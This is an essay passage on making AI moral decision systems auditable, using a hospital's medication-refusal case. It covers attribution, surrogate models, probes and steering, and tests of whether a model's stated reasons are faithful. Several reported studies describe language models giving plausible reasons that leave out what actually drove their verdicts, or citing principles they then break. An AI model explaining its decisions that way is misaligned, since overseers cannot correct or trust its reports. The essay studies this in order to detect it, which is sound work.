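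Their simulations start from consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and rational choice theory, which concerns how to choose consistently given one's goals. Peterson and Broersen conclude that people who accept these foundations can still reasonably disagree about technical issues with ethical effects. Even without a conflict between ethical theories, then, a hospital that committed itself to one theory would still have to choose the numbers. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism?*, make a similar point from the philosophical side by listing "free variables" in consequentialism on which people's intuitions conflict.

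Following this work, Peterson separates why a decision is good from why or how it came about, which is close to the difference between justification and procedure.

Designers could write down their reasons and have the system display them, much as XPLAIN kept a record of why each instruction was in its program. That would help the nurse, and it seems compatible with Peterson and Broersen's argument, provided that the screen presents the reasons as the designers'. If it displayed "I give autonomy a weight of 3 because patients' choices matter", a family might direct its objections at the software instead of at the people who chose the weight, who should answer them.

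### What to log

To audit a shortcut, a reviewer needs to know what the program left out as well as what it did. For the medication case, the record might look like this, with invented details:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Options generated | Try again; accept the refusal; ask his own doctor; ask his daughter to visit |
| Options dropped | Ask his daughter to visit, because he has told staff not to contact his family |
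| Cut-offs | The program scores at most four options and ignores anything more than 30 days ahead |
| Weights and their authors | Harm 1, benefit 1, autonomy 2; chosen by the ethics committee in March, with its reasons and one member's objection |
| Sensitivity | Asking his doctor wins at any autonomy weight from 0.5 to 7; without that option, the advice would change at 2.67 |

If a program samples its options at random, the log must include the sample, or nobody can replay the decision. If the program learned its weights from data, the log should name the data and who selected it. For reinforcement learning, the log also needs to record who set the reward and why.

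*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, puts the ethical reasoning in a separate layer of the robot's software. A reviewer then has one place to look, but the log should start where the options are generated.

Sensitivity tests should change several numbers at once. Suppose that only the first two options are available, autonomy has a weight of 2 and the program assumes that another talk is certain to work. The advice stays at "try again" if either the chance of success is lowered to 0.8 or the weight is raised to 2.2. Making both changes at once reverses the advice, by 0.4 to 0.2. A log that recorded only separate tests of each number would make the advice look less sensitive to these numbers than it is.

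The log still cannot list an option that the program never generated, so somebody has to look for it from outside. The hospital's seven requirements do not cover this. A two-option system could pass all of them without ever considering the patient's doctor, which calls for an eighth:

8. **Options.** The trace lists every option that the system generated and gives a reason for each one it dropped. A clinician who has not seen the trace reads the medical notes and lists the actions worth considering. *Unmet if* the clinician's list includes an action missing from the trace in more than three of the 30 cases.

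The clinician should preferably come from another ward, since colleagues who work together may overlook the same options.

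## What can be recovered from inside a neural network

The log of a scoring program is useful because somebody chose what each number in it means. The owner of a neural network can also print every number that makes it up, but nobody chose what those numbers mean. Training adjusts them all together, and each one usually affects the answers in many cases.

Each unit in the network multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. Anyone with the printout could in principle do this arithmetic by hand and reach the network's decision. But full visibility also requires that a person can read each step. "Hidden unit 14 has the value 0.31" isn't usefully readable, because nobody knows what unit 14 stands for, or whether it stands for anything. The hospital's developer, who has to find and correct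 the item responsible for a wrong recommendation, would be unable to do so. Changing a weight to help one patient could change the advice for others.

Length is a separate obstacle. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, calls a moral standard "surveyable" if it is short and simple enough for a person to reason with consciously, and suspects that one encyclopaedia volume would already be too long. He roughly estimates that a volume holds 200,000 program instructions. If each weight counts as one instruction, a language model with 7 billion weights would fill 35,000 volumes.

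### Guarini's networks for killing and letting die

The philosopher Marcello Guarini studied networks small enough to examine closely. *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) reports that the first learned from 22 cases. Jack killing Jill counted as permissible if innocent lives were saved, but not if Jack made a lot of money. The network did fairly well on 38 further cases, but it could become biased by sex if the training cases did not show Jack and Jill doing the same things. It also could not produce a principle or a rationale for its answers.

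*Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (Guarini, 2013) describes a later network, the Moral Case Classifier. It has 8 input units, 24 hidden units, one output unit, and 24 "context" units that store the previous values of the hidden units. It receives a case one phrase at a time: who acts, whether they kill or allow to die, and the motive or consequence. The context units retain information about earlier phrases. An output of 1 means permissible and −1 means impermissible. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 more. If every context unit feeds every hidden unit, the network has 792 weights, which would fit on a few pages.

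Guarini treated the network's 24 hidden values for each case as a point in a 24-dimensional space and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the points vary most. The first direction neatly separated permissible from impermissible cases. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents moved a case one way along it, while self-defence, relief of extreme suffering and freedom from an imposed burden moved it the other way.

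The network classified all 37 cases of killing to free oneself from an imposed burden as impermissible. Yet when Guarini measured distances in a way that allows for the shape of each cluster, an example of this kind lay closer to the permissible cases. When he replaced "kills" with a blank, producing a phrase the network had never seen, the verdict changed to permissible. "Jack kills Jill" on its own, which was not a training case either, was classified as impermissible. He inferred that in this network killing always counts against an action and freedom from a burden always counts for it. Freedom outweighs killing in the hidden layer, but the reverse is true at the output.

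The blank test is the strongest evidence here because it changes an input and observes the result. The account of the two layers is less secure. Guarini presents it as an inference that fits the observations, and changing the hidden values directly would test it.

Tolmeijer and colleagues classify Guarini's early work as an attempt to implement particularism, the view that people can make correct moral judgments without general principles. Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, had suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without such principles. But Guarini found that general tendencies, such as "killing counts against", described his network better than treating each case as an indivisible whole. Nobody had written those tendencies into the network, so even its builder had to discover them afterwards.

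### Delphi

The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model for moral judgement, in 2021. It learned from a very large collection of people's judgements about everyday situations, most of them from paid online workers. Anyone could type in a situation and receive a short verdict, such as "it's wrong", or ask which of two actions was better.

Unlike MedEthEx and Guarini's networks, Delphi accepted almost any situation, because it left the encoding to the user's choice of words. A nurse might describe the same conversation as "pressing a patient who has refused treatment" or "explaining to a frightened patient that a drug is safe". Researchers found that changing as few as three to five words, in ways that should have altered the verdict, could substantially lower the accuracy of similar classifiers.

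Delphi gave its verdict without a decision trace. GenEth can show which training case produced each clause, but Delphi's training spread every judgement over the same set of weights, so a user who disagreed had no precedent to dispute. To learn more than the verdict, a user had to study the model from outside or examine the numerical values inside it.

### Dividing the output among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the responsibility for an output. One well-known method uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. It works as follows:

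1. Choose a baseline, a reference case to compare with the real one.
2. Start from the baseline and change the inputs to their real values one at a time, noting how much each change moves the output.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of the inputs.
4. Average the movements for each input.

For the medication case, the inputs can be the differences between the two options, trying again minus accepting. With the original scores these are 4 for harm avoided, 4 for benefit and −3 for autonomy. The baseline is zero for all three, meaning that the options score the same. Suppose that two networks have learned these procedures, and that each recommends trying again if its output is above zero:

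- Network A computes max(0, harm + benefit − 4) + autonomy.
- Network B computes half of harm, plus half of benefit, plus autonomy.

Both networks output 1 for this patient. In network A, setting harm to 4 first changes nothing, because 4 − 4 is 0. Setting benefit to 4 afterwards raises the output by 4. In the opposite order, benefit adds nothing and harm adds 4. Each comes before the other in half of the orders, so each adds 2 on average. Autonomy lowers the output by 3 whatever the order. The attributions are 2 for harm, 2 for benefit and −3 for autonomy, which add up to the output of 1.

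In network B, harm and benefit add 2 each in any order and autonomy subtracts 3. The attributions are again 2, 2 and −3.

The networks differ on a second patient, who faces the same danger, so harm is 4, but for whom there is no difference in benefit and trying again lowers autonomy by only one point. Network A outputs −1 and recommends accepting his refusal. Network B outputs 1 and recommends trying again. In network A, harm has no effect on the output until the sum of harm and benefit exceeds 4, and the first patient's attributions did not show this.

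If harm and benefit can each be any whole number from 0 to 4, and autonomy any from −1 to −3, the networks' advice differs in 22 of the 75 possible combinations.

The Shapley values are correct for both networks. They divide the difference between one output and a baseline among the inputs, and many different procedures can produce the same division, so a value of 2 for harm does not show what rule the network applies to harm. The values also depend on which baseline someone chooses. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so with more inputs, programs usually estimate the averages from a sample of these orders.

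*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (Goel, Das and Chopra, 2026) applies a different attribution method to a small moral network. The network has 104,000 parameters and was trained on choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. It predicts about 77% of people's choices. In a choice between three men and three criminals, the method gave the criminals a relevance of 0.27 and the men 0.01 on each side. It also gave male and female doctors 0.03 each, although the scenario contained no doctors. The network has an input for every type of character, present or not, so the doctors' absence may have affected the result, but a family would still find that explanation hard to use.

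### Fitting a simpler model to imitate the network

An imitation model is a readable model, such as a small decision tree, trained on the network's outputs instead of ethicists' verdicts. Its builder runs the network on many cases, fits the model to the outputs and reports how often the model and the network agree.

A high rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose the imitation of network A is a tree that only checks whether harm and benefit add up to 7 or more. If they do, its answer is to try again, and otherwise it is to accept. The tree agrees with network A in 70 of the 75 combinations, or 93%. For the patient in the medication case, it gives the right answer and a short explanation, that harm and benefit add up to 8. But it ignores autonomy, which network A uses every time. In two of the five combinations where they differ, the tree would try again with a patient whose autonomy score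 is the strongest reason to leave him alone.

The 93% is also less impressive than it sounds, because network A recommends accepting in 65 of the 75 combinations, so always recommending acceptance would match it 87% of the time. In a real example, Goel and colleagues extracted a moral weight for each type of character from their network and predicted its choices with a weighted sum. The sum agreed with the network in 92.1% of test cases, but always choosing the more common answer would have scored 77.7%. The weighted sum captures much of what the network does, though it mispredicts about one choice in thirteen.

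An imitation can also be limited to cases that resemble the patient's. Near the medication case, network A is exactly harm + benefit + autonomy − 4, so a local imitation would give each input a weight of 1. These weights show how the output responds to a small change in each input, while the attributions of 2, 2 and −3 divide up the output's whole difference from the baseline. Both are right, but a nurse who saw them on one screen without this explanation would probably think one was wrong.

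The local imitation fails for other patients. If a relative has pushed a patient into refusing, for example, a private talk might score one point higher on autonomy than accepting his refusal, with no difference in harm or benefit. In that case, Network A outputs 1 and recommends the talk, but the local imitation outputs −3 and recommends accepting the refusal. An imitation therefore needs a stated range of cases to which it applies, and the decision trace should show whether the patient falls inside it.

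### Finding moral concepts with probes

Attribution and imitation can work from a network's inputs and outputs alone. Researchers can also record the values inside the network, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property of the input from these activations. To probe a language model, a researcher feeds it many labelled texts, records the activations at one layer, and finds the direction in activation space that best separates the texts by label.

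Probes detect moral concepts easily. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports near-perfect accuracy after training on only 32 pairs of examples for each moral concern. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five concerns from moral psychology (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used about 200 short scenarios for each concern, then tested the resulting directions on labelled Reddit posts. All five concerns were detectable in all seven models that had not had instruction training. Some may have been only slightly separable, since the lowest reported score on one measure was 0.55, and guessing gives 0.5.

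It is harder to establish what a probe has detected. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters whether actions were acceptable. Half of the questions cited a social rule, and half asked the model to consider the effects on those involved. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe identified the type of question perfectly on 240 test examples that followed the same templates. On 32 newly written questions, the probe got 19 right, compared with an average of 16 for guessing and 24 for a hand-made list of keywords.

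Shi concludes only that the models are sensitive to how someone poses a moral question, not that they reason by rules or by consequences. Even this sensitivity may depend heavily on vocabulary. When the prompts were neutral, the direction did not correlate with the style of reasoning the model used.

The same thing could happen with a probe for autonomy in the medication case. If most of the non-autonomous patients in the training notes were afraid, the probe might simply detect words about fear. The hospital would need notes about frightened patients who understand the drug and calm patients who are misinformed.

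A direction can also carry more than one meaning. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-14B on 175 statements about values, such as whether abortion should be legal. The main direction of variation at one layer correlated at 0.892 with whether the model supported a statement. But this direction was almost the same as the one that separated true from false statements about the order of the alphabet, with a correlation of 0.995. An investigator who saw a high score along it in the medication case could not tell whether the score reflected approval of another conversation or only agreement that the drug was safe.

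### Changing the values inside

A probe shows that information is present in the network but not that the network uses it. Researchers test for use by changing the activations while the model runs, either adding a chosen direction (steering) or removing it (ablation). If steering changes the answer, the direction is enough to influence it, and if ablation does, the model was relying on that direction.

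Steering often has large effects. Yu and colleagues steered all 14 models along the directions for the five concerns. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. This is strong evidence that steering changes questionnaire answers, but a model's answers might favor compassion more strongly while its advice about the patient stays the same.

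Shi measured judgements about particular actions and found that steering Qwen2.5-7B shifted its preference for "acceptable" over "unacceptable" by an average of 0.4 to 1.7 standard deviations, depending on the type of question. Steering a model in any direction probably disturbs it somewhat, so the effect needs to be compared with that of random directions. At a lower strength, the chosen direction moved the measure by 1.72, and two random ones moved it by 0.78 and 0.64. The chosen direction had a larger effect, but almost any direction could have produced a large part of it. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* acknowledges that its own steering checks lack this comparison.

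Lu and colleagues used a different control, which was to test steering on choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana". Steering hardly affected these choices, with a slope of 0.03, but strongly changed the model's choices between good and bad words, with a slope of 0.80. This makes it less likely that steering was just disturbing the model in general. Steering also changed the reasons that the model wrote out, which then supported the new answer.

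Ablation has given weaker results. In Shi's experiment, removing the directions had almost no selective effect. Goel and colleagues found 45 units in one layer of their small network that carried its moral scoring, and a classifier could read the scoring from them with 95.6% accuracy. Removing those units lowered the network's agreement with the weighted sum by only 1.2 percentage points. Removing random groups of the same size did almost nothing, so the 45 units do contribute, but much less than one might expect from the 95.6% accuracy, presumably because other parts of the network carry similar information.

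This seriously limits what an accident investigator can conclude. Suppose strengthening a direction that seems to represent the patient's false belief can change the recommendation, but removing it makes no difference. The investigator would know that the direction could have produced the recommendation, but not whether it did.

Findings from one model may not hold for the next, so a hospital that updated its model would have to repeat the whole investigation. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict which of five ethical theories a model was drawing on at each step of its reasoning. Another language model had supplied the labels by scoring the written steps. On a standard measure of error, the probes' predictions were 17 to 22% closer to those labels than predictions based only on the step number. The probes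 worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen2.5-72B. In Qwen, steering strengthened the link between keeping to one theory and answering correctly, but in Llama it removed the link.

*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) records which neurons become active on moral prompts and what they seem to respond to, but it makes no causal claims and offers its explanations as hypotheses to test. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses steering to control how far a model's verdict depends on details such as whether the hostages in a dilemma are strangers or relatives. That control could be useful even if nobody fully understood the mechanism, but it would not explain a decision to a patient.

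All of these methods need access to the activations. A hospital that only sends text to a company's model and receives text back cannot use them and would have to rely on the company's own investigation.

### Telling a faithful explanation from a plausible one

The explanation "Harm 2, benefit 2, autonomy −3" looks sensible for both networks, and a panel of clinicians might well approve it. Approval is evidence that an explanation is plausible, but to find out whether it is faithful, someone has to use it to predict what the network will do and then check the prediction.

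| Check | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions from a baseline of 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, −3 | 2, 2, −3 |
| Attributions from a baseline of 2, 2, −2 | 2, 2, −1 | 1, 1, −1 |
| Fall in the output if benefit drops from 4 to 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Highest benefit at which the advice becomes "accept" | 3 | 2 |
| Output for the second patient | −1 (accept) | 1 (try again) |

If a reader takes "benefit: 2" to mean that the output would fall by 2 without the benefit, the explanation is faithful for network B but misleading for network A.

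Several tests can expose the difference in a real system:

- **Change what the explanation names.** The output should move by about the predicted amount. Changing things that the explanation leaves out should have little effect.
- **Predict new cases in advance.** The most useful are cases on which rival explanations disagree. A case picked at random from the 75 would separate networks A and B only 29% of the time, while the second patient separates them at once.
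- **Compare with something crude.** A probe should beat a list of keywords, a steering direction should beat random directions of the same size, and an imitation should beat always giving the commonest answer.
- **Scramble the network's weights.** If the method still produces much the same explanation, it is describing the input and not the network.
- **Swap internal values between matched cases.** The tester runs the model on two notes that differ only in whether the patient understands the drug, then copies the suspected activations from one run into the other. If they carry that fact to the decision, the advice should change with them.

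The first test changes one input alone, which can create a patient who could not exist or who is unlike any in the training data. A network's response to such a patient may reveal little about how it treats ordinary ones. The tester should use realistic pairs of patients where possible.

The hospital could also test the maker's explanation method by planting a rule for it to find. It could train a copy of the network on altered verdicts, in which staff always try again if the patient needs an interpreter, and give the copy to the maker without mentioning the change. If the method does not find the interpreter rule, the hospital has little reason to trust it when it finds nothing wrong with the original network.

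## What a language model's stated reasons show

A hospital that sends text to a company's language model but cannot see its internal values can still read the reasons the model writes. In the medication case, the model might write "Try again, because he has misunderstood what the drug does". The rule system would print almost the same sentence to report a rule it applied. The language model produces the sentence the same way it produces the recommendation, by predicting what text should come next, and a reader cannot tell from the sentence whether the patient's misunderstanding affected the advice.

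### Reasons before and after the answer

A chain of thought is reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. A user can ask for one by telling the model to think step by step, and developers have trained "reasoning models" to write one without being asked. Reasons that the model gives after its answer are called a post-hoc explanation.

The order of the reasons and the answer matters because a language model writes a little at a time, and everything it has written becomes part of its input. A chain of thought written before the answer can therefore influence it, while an explanation written afterwards cannot, though it may still identify the right cause.

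Neither text is a decision trace like MYCIN's, which anyone with the rules could repeat line by line. A language model does billions of multiplications between two sentences of a chain of thought, and no rule that a reader could apply leads from one sentence to the next. Users may not see the original text either. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, notes that companies with closed models tend to show only a generated summary.

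Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, compared reasoning before a decision with reasoning after it on 640 dilemmas about a car whose brakes fail. When one group was larger, models that reasoned first scored 0.79 on a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, and models that decided first scored 0.64. Reasons written before the decision were split almost evenly between consequences and duties, while those written afterwards leaned towards consequences.

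The reasons models wrote before deciding also correlated more strongly with their decisions. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that a chain of thought is more faithful, but grant that they cannot establish causation. The correlations are across whole models, so even if models that often mention the number of lives also tend to save more lives, that is weak evidence about why one model made a particular choice.

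In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict. Asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after changed 22.8% of verdicts. When the researchers ran an identical prompt three times, the verdicts differed on only 8.3% of posts. A hospital that changes whether its model explains before or after deciding has therefore in effect changed the system.

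### Brophy's case for partial transparency

In *Black Box Deployed*, the philosopher Matthew Brophy (2025) calls the demand for full transparency from a language model a category error. He traces the demand to the way people judge one another, since we want to know what someone intended before we assign blame. But a language model has no human mind to look into. Its decisions are spread across billions of parameters, and nobody can locate a coherent reason among them. Brophy asks instead what kind of access people need to oversee and correct such a system.

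A language model's stated reasons can offer partial transparency, which means accessible, useful insight into how the system reached its decision, even though its statistical operations stay opaque. A chain of thought can provide this. So can what Brophy calls "sound confabulation", an explanation that may not reflect the actual cause of a decision but gives a coherent and ethically well-reasoned justification for it. In one example, the brakes of a driverless bus fail, and the bus later reports that it identified five people on the left and two on the right and prioritised minimising casualties.

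Partial transparency in this sense is looser than partial visibility, because a sound confabulation need not include or even approximate any of the system's steps.

The category error also seems narrower than Brophy suggests. Looking for a language model's intentions may be a mistake, but the hospital can still ask which fact about the patient changed the advice. That question is about causes and does not assume that the model has intentions, and an experiment can help answer it.

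### Why an audit needs the cause

Suppose a model more readily accepts refusals from patients who need an interpreter, and each time writes a thoughtful paragraph about respect for autonomy. An auditor could read a thousand of these paragraphs and find all of them sound. A developer who believed them would adjust how the model handles autonomy, but patients who need an interpreter might keep getting the same advice. This would fail the hospital's sixth requirement, that correcting the responsible item must change the recommendation.

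Brophy expects partial transparency to help developers find "moral bugs" and audit a system's behaviour, but also warns that mistaking a rationalisation for causal reasoning can lead people to misplace their trust and fail to recognise misalignment. Both claims can hold only if the auditor has another way to find out what caused the decision.

The quality of an argument doesn't help much here, because a hard case usually has good arguments on both sides. To test whether MoReBench's grading was fair, experts wrote high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The average scores for the two sides, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly. Grading should be even-handed in this way, but the result also means that a patient could receive either of two opposite recommendations with equally good reasons.

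A confabulated explanation can still be useful if its argument is sound. The nurse can weigh it as she would a colleague's opinion, and the family can dispute it. The hospital should store it as a proposed justification, separately from the decision trace, and not rely on it to meet the Court of Justice's requirement to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied".

### The comparison with human reasoning

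Brophy responds to such worries by arguing that people confabulate too. Brophy cites the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Joshua Greene, who hold that people often reach a moral judgement through emotion or intuition and find reasons for it later. On Brophy's view, it would be unfair to hold machines to an ideal that people do not meet.

The psychological findings may well be right, but they are mainly a reason to be careful with people's explanations. Hospitals are already careful, at least after a death, when investigators compare a nurse's account with the notes, the drug chart and what her colleagues remember. A hidden bias in a model can also affect patients on every ward that uses it, whereas a nurse's bias affects only her own patients.

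The comparison also overlooks that machines are easier to test. In an afternoon, a hospital can present the same patient to a language model 200 times, with one detail changed and the model keeping no memory of earlier trials. It can't do this with a nurse, so it can reasonably expect better evidence about the model than about the nurse.

### What changed the verdict, and what the reasons mentioned

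The usual experiment dates from 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues added hidden cues that pushed models towards a particular answer and checked whether the models' stated reasons mentioned the cues. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues extended the work to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) recount in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that in both studies the models often gave fluent reasoning that left out what had driven their answers.

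In a moral example from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a model answered "yes" to a question about someone's behaviour, but "no" when the prompt included a cue about the user's opinion. Its chain of thought did not mention that opinion. After training meant to make its reasoning more faithful, the model wrote out the case for "yes", stated that it was deferring to the user and answered "no". This one selected example suggests that training can reduce such omissions, but it does not show how common they are.

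A case from van Nuenen and Sachdeva is closer to the nurse's problem. A man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question, about whether he had been wrong to question her decision, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Three of the four then blamed him. In the explanations the researchers quote, the models call him "paternalistic" or fault him for not respecting her autonomy. He had treated her the same way in both versions, and none of the quoted explanations mentions the changed sentence.

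Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short, unrelated passages before moral questions, such as descriptions of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. On 250 Reddit posts, the passages shifted the probability of a verdict by up to 28 percentage points on average. A classifier for five kinds of moral value found no significant variation between passages in the values the models' reasons appealed to. Together, these results are only indirect evidence of unfaithfulness, because the classifier did not check whether the reasons mentioned the picnic or the smell.

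The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that hidden cues are becoming less useful as a test, because newer models seldom fall for them. In their alternative, a second model sees the first model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a similar one, both with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the second model's errors that the explanation removes:

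(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% scores 25%, because it covers 5 of the 20 percentage points between 80% and perfect accuracy. Scores ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the explanations carried information. But the average for moral dilemmas was only 6%, the lowest of the seven subjects, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. A score of 6% would raise accuracy from 80% to only 81.2%.

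Most of the benefit also came from information that another model could supply. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family. The largest fall in score was for the GPT-5 family, from 35.9% to 31.7%. The difference is some evidence of self-knowledge.

Between 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car drive on and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. It spared the women both times, but a reader relying on the principle it cited would have predicted that it would drive on again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

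A model can also cite a factor that had little effect on its decision. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, tested GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in settings such as healthcare. Each model could choose whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150 and a cancelled one scored nothing. The reasons they gave for inspecting were almost always about expected value, meaning gains and losses weighted by their probability.

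If every missed problem led to a failure, inspection would be worth 150 points times the chance of a problem, or 15 points at a 10% chance and 105 points at 70%, before the deduction for inspecting. A model that decided by this calculation should respond strongly to the probability, but raising it from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points.

Tafveez then took cases where a model had skipped the evidence and changed one factor at a time. Removing the cost of inspection reversed 91–100% of these decisions, and making the possible harm more severe reversed 79–100%. Raising the probability to 70% reversed 9% for o3, 19% for GPT-5.5, 30% for Sonnet and 66% for Opus, yet the models still often cited probability in their reasons. They mostly left out how the prompt presented the evidence, for example as a named report or as loose background records, although this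 could strongly affect close decisions. Tafveez selected cases in which each change could matter, so the results show that these changes can reverse a decision, but not how often they would in general.

### Grading the moral reasoning itself

Other researchers grade the content of the reasoning. For MoReBench, 53 specialists in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, with at least 20 per dilemma. A criterion might require the reasoning to identify everyone affected. Each has a weight between −3, for a serious fault, and +3, for something essential. A language model then judges whether a chain of thought meets each criterion.

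The 14 models satisfied 72–86% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 27–65% of the criteria for explaining how competing considerations bear on one another. In the medication case, a model might mention both the danger to the patient and his right to refuse without explaining why one should outweigh the other.

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that these results make the models look worse than they are. The models had written ordinary answers, which were scored against the philosophers' lists of everything a good analysis might contain. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write their own lists of criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, the lists from three leading models covered 84–89% of what the philosophers' lists contained, compared with scores of 68–72% for the same models' ordinary answers. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers'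 lists broke the benchmark's own rule about generality, and that rewriting those lists raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

Their argument is a convincing defence of what models know about ethics, but that knowledge is poor evidence of how a model decides. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the philosophers' considerations. But when Shaw and colleagues had the same model choose between a clearly right and a clearly wrong action, an unpleasant, unrelated passage lowered the probability of the right one by an average of 30 points.

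Kasat and colleagues looked directly for mismatches between models' reasons and their choices. They classified more than 600 responses from 13 models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with about 20% for people. In most models the reasons and choices broadly matched, but some, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for choices that seemed to fit a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral decoupling".

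That finding depends on assigning stages to choices, which is doubtful. In one of the dilemmas, a man could steal a drug to save his wife, and someone at any stage might defend either stealing it or leaving it. Kohlberg therefore scored people's reasons rather than their choices. A mismatch between reasons and choices is much clearer when a model states a principle and then breaks it, as GPT-5.2 did.

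### A changed-detail test for the medication case

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness (2026)* offers a definition that a hospital can use without access to a model's internal values. Change one thing in the prompt, then compare whether the decision changed with whether the new explanation mentions the change. For the medication case, the test could work as follows:

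1. Write the patient's notes in a fixed format, and fix the wording of the prompt and the order of reasons and recommendation.
2. Make a copy that changes one morally irrelevant detail. The patient is now a retired judge instead of a retired bus driver.
3. Make another copy of the original that changes one relevant detail. The patient now understands the drug and refuses it because of a long-standing religious belief, instead of a mistaken fear.
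4. Run each version 200 times, starting a new conversation each time.
5. Count the recommendations. Two clinicians, working separately, also count how often the reasons rely on the changed detail. Repeating it in a summary of the case does not count.

The irrelevant detail should replace another of similar length, because adding any text can have an effect. In the study by Shaw and colleagues, unpleasant passages lowered the probability of the right action by up to 30 points compared with no passage, but by at most 9 points compared with a neutral passage.

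The results might look like these invented figures:

| Version | "Try again" | Reasons that rely on the changed detail |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 of 200 | Not applicable |
| Retired judge | 140 of 200 | 3 of 200 |
| Religious belief | 20 of 200 | 188 of 200 |

In the last row, the advice changed for a good reason and the model nearly always gave that reason, which is what the hospital wants. The row for the judge shows that his former job also affected the advice, by 20 percentage points, but the model's stated reasons almost never relied on it. If the model referred more often to his "considered wishes", it changed its reasons to suit the new advice without naming the cause. A tester who looked only at the last row would probably miss this and call the explanations faithful.

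Conversely, the reasons might often rely on his job even though the advice stayed the same. The mentions of his job would then have no bearing on the advice, much like the references to probability in Tafveez's experiment.

The repetitions are necessary because models give different answers to identical prompts. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva made trivial edits to the Reddit posts in their study, 7.5% of verdicts changed, no more than they would expect from rerunning the same post. With 200 runs of each version, the margin of error on the 20-point difference is about 8 points. With 20 runs it would be about 24 points, and the effect of the patient's job could be mistaken for chance.

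Even a clear result describes the system, not a particular decision. The model recommended accepting the refusal in 20 runs for the bus driver and 60 for the judge, so the job seems to account for about 40 of those 60. The test does not show which 40, so it could not settle whether a real judge's job decided his case.

The hospital should repeat the test on the auditor's 30 cases and with other irrelevant details changed, such as the patient's sex or address, because a good result covers only the details that were tested. Some versions should change two details at once, as in the sensitivity tests for a scoring program and as the test by Mayne and colleagues also allows.

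The nurse's screen also has to identify an input that would reverse the recommendation if it changed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on clinical uses of language models, treats this as a separate ability from citing facts that support the current answer. A model may be good at one and poor at the other, so the auditor still has to rerun it with changed inputs even if it passes the changed-detail test.

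## Why explaining a decision takes specialists

The changed-detail test works only if somebody has already decided which details should affect the advice, for example that a patient's religious belief should and his former job should not. Clinicians can count how often a model's reasons rely on each detail, but which details should matter is an ethical question. Checking any of these systems takes a similar mix of skills. A reviewer needs domain knowledge to check the encoding (medicine and nursing in the medication case), technical knowledge of the program or model to follow the procedure, and knowledge of ethics, including the standard objections to a given reason, to assess the justification.

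### One complaint and three errors

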